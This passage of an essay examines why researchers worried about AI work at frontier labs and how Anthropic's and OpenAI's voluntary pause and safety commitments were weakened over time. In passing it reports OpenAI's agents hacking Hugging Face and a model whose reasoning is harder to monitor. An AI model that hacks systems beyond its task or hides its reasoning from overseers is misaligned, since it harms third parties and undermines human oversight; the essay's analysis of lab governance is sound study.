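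Four mechanisms could bring worried people into a lab and keep them there. The labs have the compute, they pay extremely well, people talk themselves into what they already want to do, and those who object tend to leave. Most of the staff may also simply have concluded that the work was right.

### Access to compute

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts industry's latest share above 90%, and the computing power used for notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a university that bought no new chips would fall behind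 by a factor of 36 in three years.

Public money has not closed the gap. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent national AI research resource. Anthropic spent more than that on compute in an average day in the first half of the year, although the award is for an operations centre, not chips. The foundation also funded 19% of the proposals it received in fiscal 2025, down from 26%, so academics spend more time on applications that fail.

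But plenty of research doesn't need frontier compute. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that computing power was associated with more citations but not strongly linked to whether researchers worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looks at research on language and reaches the conclusion in its title. Labs also give outsiders some access. *After the Award* (2026) covers ten programmes that offer academics models, credits or computing power, several of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, credits for querying a model don't let researchers examine its internals.

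The job figures also fit the access explanation badly. In 2022, 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 79 into academia. In 2024, the numbers were 288 and 145. Industry's share fell from 77% to 65% while the gap in compute was growing, and Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the brain drain story. Companies may have hired fewer new PhDs than they could have. The figures also cover every kind of AI job in industry, so they can't show what happened at a few frontier labs. Still, if compute were the main attraction, industry's share should probably have risen.

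### Pay, shares and prestige

Pay differs widely even among organisations that all want the same safety experts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices, senior roles | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

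A safety researcher can earn a comfortable living at METR, so salary alone gives her little reason to prefer a lab. Stock makes a much bigger difference. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few people received far more. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years. He declined, then accepted when Meta roughly doubled the offer.

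Shares also reward people for staying. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At a Stanford event in November, a professor asked him why he had kept them. He answered, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

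Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up equity when he left in 2024 so that he could criticise the company. OpenAI said soon afterwards that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Cases like his show that money doesn't keep everyone from leaving, but there are no comparable accounts from people who considered leaving and decided they couldn't afford to.

Employees who plan to give their money away can have the same conflict of interest as those who plan to keep it. WPXI reports that Anthropic matches shares that its staff pledge to charity, and its founders have said they will give away 80% of theirs. Someone who intends to spend the money on malaria nets or AI safety has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise.

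Prestige is harder to measure. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that many people worried about AI want to "pull some lever that feels important", and that the largest levers tend to come with money, status and closeness to power.

### Reasoning under interest

In motivated reasoning, a wish for a particular conclusion affects how someone weighs the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student represented the injured rider and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement with real money at stake. Some pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and others afterwards. Among pairs who learned their sides first, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of the others. Learning their sides first also pushed their predictions of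 a judge's award further apart, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

In *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), students tested their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who believed it meant they were healthy.

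Researchers who accept a lab's offer and then work out whether the lab is good for the world are like the students who learned their side first. They may read every argument and still check the unwelcome ones harder. However, these experiments lasted minutes, while lab researchers argue with well-informed critics for years. Those arguments could correct a bias or give researchers practice at defending it. Critics who have built careers on warning about the labs also have a stake in not changing their minds.

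While writing his history of the field, Ngo reread an old post that criticised the safety community for not challenging AI companies, and discovered that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. He now finds his earlier attitude sycophantic and says it horrifies him.

Coxon's account is more ambiguous. He had worried about superintelligence since reading a book on it at school, but at OpenAI he worked on pretraining rather than safety. A friend argued this work could be dangerous for the world and tried to persuade him to move, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon, who said it "felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime," stayed because he assumed governments would coordinate to slow things down if they had to.

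This assumption let him carry on with work he enjoyed, so it is natural to suspect motivated reasoning. It could also have been an honest mistake about governments. People who have changed their minds often describe their earlier selves as more self-deceived than they were, so these accounts are better evidence that the bias is possible than of how common it is.

The counterfactual argument is especially tempting for an individual, because a lab could hire someone else for most jobs. In his resignation thread, Coxon urged lab researchers not to keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was all happening anyway. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread in Turkish.

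### Who leaves and who remains

The share of a lab's employees who think it is moving too fast can fall without anyone changing their mind, if those employees leave at a higher rate than the others. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees hold this view. Each year 30% of them and 10% of the others leave, and 20% of the replacements hold it too. After three years about 127 employees hold the view, and the number eventually settles at about 77.

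The effect is much weaker in a lab that grows quickly. If this lab doubled every year with the same departure rates, objectors would never fall below 17% of the staff, because new arrivals would far outnumber departures. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to roughly 4,000 in 2025, so hiring probably changed its culture more than departures did. Lab staff interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "deep believers" often join frontier labs from academia.

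OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's compute. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI closed the team and said it would integrate the group into its wider research.

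Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by people known for their concern about safety. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that April over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

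Four of the eight, including Leike and Kokotajlo, had apparently not signed the letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed during the board crisis six months earlier. Four people is a small number, but this is what one would expect from selection.

Some researchers also moved between labs rather than leaving the industry. Leike went to Anthropic. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also left for Anthropic that August and soon moved on to another start-up. If objectors gather at one company, the others lose critics. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks as Anthropic's staff had.

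**Coxon's resignation.** Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it might later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger stayed despite agreeing, which counts against the strongest version of the selection story, in which only people who see no problem remain. Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, had left Anthropic's safety team for METR a couple of weeks earlier.

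On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face that July.

The dispute began when The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the leaker, which he denies.

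OpenAI's research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Their full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, does not identify the further breach.

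The researchers give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies. They deny being the source of the article and point out that it damaged their own work. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

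Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. A simple purge of critics is unlikely, because the company had tolerated a good deal of open dissent. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, and 394 employees had signed the petition for slower development without losing their jobs. But the three's work also involved showing outsiders where OpenAI's safeguards were failing.

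The dismissals could strengthen selection even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. That had not happened when OpenAI said later in October that it had run a pilot placing METR and Redwood Research staff inside the company. However, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

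### Should safety researchers work at a frontier lab?

People who recommend lab jobs to safety researchers argue that labs have the strongest models and many of the best colleagues. Insiders also learn about dangers first and can argue against a bad decision before the company makes it. The three dismissed researchers are good evidence for this. Within about a year, they had helped to expose the scale of the Hugging Face attack and to put unmonitorable reasoning on the agenda of OpenAI's leaders. Wang's letter credits her with the term "pacing", which Altman and Amodei later took up.

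Their dismissal is equally good evidence against working at a lab. An employee has influence only as long as her employer allows it, and OpenAI ended theirs in one afternoon. Critics of lab work add that companies quickly turn safety research into better products, as happened with RLHF. They also doubt that an insider could warn outsiders effectively. The most sensitive information goes to a few senior people, anyone who speaks out can probably do so only once, and there may never be a clear moment to do it.

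The critics' case is strongest against jobs that mainly make models more capable. A worried person who takes such a job contributes directly to what she fears, in exchange for a small chance of influencing the company. The critics' case is weaker against work on security or on detecting deception, because a lab without good staff in those areas would probably build the same models and protect them less well.

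80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, has made a similar distinction. In a review of jobs at leading AI companies, it said such a job could be the best option for some readers and very harmful for others, and it urged particular caution about roles that advance capabilities. When a critic asked it in 2024 to remove OpenAI from its job board, it kept listing OpenAI positions it considered relevant to safety or security.

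The choice between joining a lab and going without access to its systems is also becoming less stark. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, except for some information such as the designs of its models. Evaluators with this access can study frontier systems without owning shares in the lab or reporting to the people who sell its products. But METR employs far fewer people than the labs do, so most safety researchers who want such access still face that choice.

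### Did they simply believe in the work?

Lab staff usually explain their choice by saying that AI is coming, that it matters enormously and that they can help it go well. If this is the real reason, they should have held these views before anyone offered them a job, and should sometimes turn down better-paid work that they believe in less.

The careers of the dismissed researchers fit the first prediction, since they clearly didn't adopt their concern about safety to suit their employer. Korbak wrote his doctorate on training language models to be safer, Balesni was a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Before they joined OpenAI, the three had also started an influential paper on monitoring how models reason.

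Amodei said in 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned down enormous offers from Meta, and that some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. This is good evidence that they cared about more than money, although Amodei had an interest in telling the story and his staff held shares they could expect to rise in value.

Lab staff may also have believed in rapid progress because they saw it first. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views* said that people inside labs remember which arguments for an imminent slowdown turned out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. The insiders have been largely right about the pace. But being right that AI will soon be very powerful doesn't mean that one should help build it, and it is easy to move from the first belief to the second when an attractive job depends on it.

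Sincere belief therefore explains quite well why people entered the field and why some preferred one lab to another. It explains less well why so many who thought the technology might be catastrophic chose to help make it more powerful. A better test would compare what researchers wrote about the labs before they received an offer with what they wrote a year after accepting or refusing it. If only those who accepted became more favourable, the likely cause would be self-interest or the influence of their colleagues.

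Coxon's case is a little like that test in reverse. He had no job or unvested shares at Anthropic left to protect when he said at Stanford in November that he was not sure leaving had been right. He thought he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

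## Promises to hold back, and why they loosen

Coxon worried that Anthropic might compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he had not seen it do so. AI developers have tried to address this worry by promising to stop, slow down or make way for others if the technology becomes too dangerous. They have kept some of the easier promises but weakened or dropped more ambitious ones, sometimes shortly before those would have become hard to keep.

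### The commitment problem

A company can sincerely promise to pause and later have a strong reason to break its word, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a lab gains trust worth 10 points from staff, investors and regulators by promising to pause if its models become dangerous. It would lose 60 points by pausing, but it sees only a 10% chance of ever having to, so the expected loss is 6 points and the promise is worth making. If its models do become dangerous, the lab has already had its 10 points, and pausing would still lose it 60. If it would lose only 20 by breaking the promise, it carries on.

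Anyone who can do the same calculation will doubt the promise from the start. If a regulator would fine the lab 80 points for breaking the promise, the lab would pause. The promise would still be worth making, since the lab gains 10 points and expects to lose 6. The threat of a fine helps an honest lab by making its promise believable.

The fine works only if the regulator can tell when the lab should have paused. If the lab alone decides whether its models are dangerous, it can avoid the fine by deciding that they aren't. A promise to hold back therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can check, and an outside party that can make breaking the promise worse for the lab than keeping it.

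People in the field often compare such promises to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. The ropes worked because he couldn't undo them. The main argument against binding promises about AI is that the technology changes every few months, and a developer would still be bound if keeping the promise became dangerous.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

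In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, while ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to survive and copy themselves without human help. Each level required stricter security and safeguards than the one below.

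Anthropic's central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe enough for their level. The company would test for danger every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training. If a model had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights (the trained parameters) and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

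Anthropic ruled out competition as an excuse. To avoid a race to the bottom, it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

The promise had a fairly clear trigger but no outside enforcement. Anthropic designed the tests, judged the results and could change the policy if its board agreed, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On the day of publication, it openly described the commitments as its current best guess, which it expected to revise quickly. But *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting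 the policy unilaterally. A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its rivals do, while a conditional one binds it only if they act likewise.

### The first changes

Anthropic's commitment became partly conditional in October 2024, well before the change that made headlines. Under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger, according to the passage Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

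Smaller changes also made the policy easier to keep. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of them, in which it admits that it once finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do so, and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users who got around a model's safeguards.

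Each of these reasons is plausible, and version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Still, most of the changes loosened requirements that Anthropic had missed or was about to face. Throughout this period, Anthropic kept describing the policy in strong terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would keep risks acceptable.

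### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment. A week earlier, Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a different reason, a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," according to Futurism.

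| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May help to justify going ahead, if the board and the Trust approve |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances to make one affordable | No such promise |
| Telling the public | Share test results where possible | Publish a report on overall risk every three to six months |

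Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep detailed records of how it develops its models, test their behaviour and produce a report that an outsider reviews. Unlike the recommendation, this plan mostly describes work to do rather than how safe the result must be, so Anthropic could complete it and still be far from safe.

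An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
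- **All its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety.
- **One competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe a change in Anthropic's baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

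The collective-action argument is right that a lab that pauses alone loses ground, but it doesn't show that pausing alone achieves nothing. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. The labs in his model are all equally careful, so the benefit would be smaller if the safest lab were the one that paused. To conclude that its own pause would make the world less safe, Anthropic has to assume both that it is considerably more careful than its rivals and that they would hardly react.

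### What worked, according to Anthropic

In its own assessment of the policy, published alongside version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with forcing it to develop classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them.

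The thresholds did not produce the agreement about danger that Anthropic had hoped for. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, stronger models are available. Governments also moved more slowly than the company had expected. Some of the protections it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND concluded in a report that no one could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

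Holden Karnofsky, who had once argued for tool AIs, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is the most detailed defence of the rewrite. He never saw a voluntary pause as a central aim of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

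His best argument is that the pause commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, perhaps for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not that capable or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

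This is the trigger problem as it arises inside a company. It is at least as strong an argument against letting a company judge its own trigger as against promising to pause. An outside body could have made the judgment, although Anthropic notes that no well-established organisation does this kind of review.

Karnofsky also thinks that people work harder toward a goal they can reach. He suggests that a runner in a 5-kilometre race will do better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Version 3.0 therefore requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not strictly bind itself to meet. There is some evidence that this works. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic had until January 2027 to build an internal system that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for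 them, and that it finished in October 2026. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the work was useful and required little sacrifice, so meeting such a goal is weak evidence of whether a company would stop training a model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics mostly agreed that the old policy had become unworkable, but they objected to what Anthropic had gained from it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Others wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

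Much of the argument concerned Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later agreed with Coxon that the company had no plan. In 2023 he argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that policies of this kind were a more concrete first step than a general call for a pause. When someone complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it stated where the lines were, and had not promised that they would never move. His words can be read that way, but a line that a company can move when it gets there gives outsiders very little protection, which was the critic's point.

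Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it, and pointed to his own earlier writing on escape clauses. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent but said his colleagues had not. Another commenter objected that few people had mentioned the money at stake. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and both stood to gain greatly from the sale of shares.

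The 2023 text supports the critics. Anthropic wrote that it committed to pause, called the policy unilateral and rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Anthropic's defenders have a stronger case for the period after October 2024, when a close reader of the policy could find the exception for careless rivals. Williams and Freund write that even then, Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct that impression. Karnofsky also holds the company responsible for it.

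Some critics had already been disappointed once, over what they understood to be a promise by Anthropic not to push the frontier. Moskovitz and Gwern had both come away from conversations with Amodei with that understanding. Ruben Bloom, whom Zvi quotes, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic had committed to this, as a reason to worry less. When the company's models reached the frontier, he writes, the scaling policy became the reason to worry less. Habryka remembers staff telling him that any promise about the frontier had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company.

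Nobody has produced a public document in which Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier. The closest is its March 2023 statement that it did not wish to speed up AI progress. Habryka concedes that the evidence is largely private. But several people independently remember much the same assurance, and Zvi argues that Anthropic must at least have known what they believed. Some staff probably gave the assurance, and the company probably benefited from it. It is unclear whether its leaders ever meant it as a promise.

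Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much its models added to the danger. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

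Their main worry is that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies release will not have the same effect. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, goes further and blames the companies for the race itself, because they resisted laws that would have made their voluntary promises binding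 on everyone.

Some legal penalties for breaking these promises now exist, but they are small. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own published safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### What changed after February

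Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the revisions did not all change it in the same direction. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company could still choose to pause. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations in the appendix. This expresses an attitude, and no outcome would violate it. Version 3.2 was a more solid improvement. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and requires that the Trust approve the reviewers.

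Other changes were narrower. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. It also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model doesn't cross it if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define.

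By 10 November, Anthropic was treating that threshold as met. Version 3.0 had taken it from the higher of the two AI research thresholds in the old policy. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once that threshold was met, and that he saw no way to achieve this within two years without a pause or an equally severe slowdown. The threshold's definition had changed since then, and Anthropic might have used the exception for careless rivals, but the old promise would probably have taken effect within nine months of Anthropic dropping it.

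The appendix did not clearly require a delay in November either. Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI, and nobody had shown that every competitor had contained the risk. Anthropic therefore did more than these promises required when it postponed its next training run by six weeks.

### Three promises from OpenAI

**Making way for a rival.** OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, contains an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

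In 2018 that was a remote prospect. In late 2026 the timing condition is plausibly met, since AI already does much of the programming at leading labs and Anthropic believes AI has dramatically accelerated research. The other conditions are harder to apply. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a careful project, but it isn't clear that it will get there before OpenAI, and many critics deny that it is careful enough. If both companies are equally close, the Charter doesn't settle which should stop competing.

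Only OpenAI can decide that the conditions of its promise are met, and it would then have to give up its business. OpenAI and Anthropic did discuss a merger during the 2023 board crisis, but OpenAI was then in danger of collapse. The promise also made more sense when there were few serious projects. If OpenAI joined Anthropic today, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers would carry on.

**Compute for alignment.** In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, spread over four years. This is much less than 20% of the compute it would use over those years. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and its supply then tripled annually, the team's 20 units, spread evenly, would be 5% of the first year's compute and less than 0.2% of the fourth year's.

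But Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI closed the team that month, less than a year into its four-year plan. The promise did not require OpenAI to stop anything, and a single percentage should have been easy to check. But OpenAI did not publish how much compute the team received, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left.

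In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Under this clause, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

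These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. If several developers adopt such clauses, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, because a company that stays only slightly more careful than the least careful one still lowers its own standard when that company does.

### When companies did hold back

Developers have sometimes held back when no promise required it. Anthropic withheld the first version of Claude from the public in 2022. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that could use its hacking ability for defence, and it later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. OpenAI paused training after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's delay followed in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI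 models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

The 2022 decision may have been the largest sacrifice, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, though nobody knows whether Claude would have done as well as ChatGPT. Anthropic lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and at least six weeks through the November delay. It is hard to judge from outside how much OpenAI lost by pausing. In his essay on the November delay, quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Zvi replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

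In these cases the companies knew much more than they could have when writing a policy years earlier. Mythos had shown that it could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company. The restraint was also limited, since Anthropic could keep using Mythos in its own research and each company could resume when it chose. Under the old scaling policy, a pause might have lasted for years, until Anthropic met a standard that it thought no company could meet alone.

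The policies explain little of this behaviour. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it removed the references to hacking, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Two months later it restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. So far he has been right. The companies slowed down for only weeks or months, and mostly for reasons outside their policies.

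Zvi similarly has more hope that a lab will take a stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later. His example is Anthropic's refusal, around the time of the rewrite, to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Anthropic kept to its position despite these consequences, on an issue where everyone could see whether it had given in.

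However, a last-minute decision to hold back can't do everything a promise can. Rivals will slow down in response only if they expect the restraint to last, and governments and employees can't plan around a decision that nobody has made yet. Karnofsky has said he wrote down the circumstances in which he would want Anthropic to pause alone, but he has kept the document private, so nobody outside can tell whether those circumstances have arrived.

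## Attempts to slow down together

A rule that bound every developer would remove the best excuse for breaking a promise to hold back, because nobody would fall behind by keeping the promise. If competition is the only reason worried developers keep building frontier systems, they should welcome such a rule and work to get one. Several publicly asked for one in 2026. Asking takes little effort, so what they lobbied for and how they behaved while they waited are better evidence of whether they want it.

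### From a brake pedal to a proposed law

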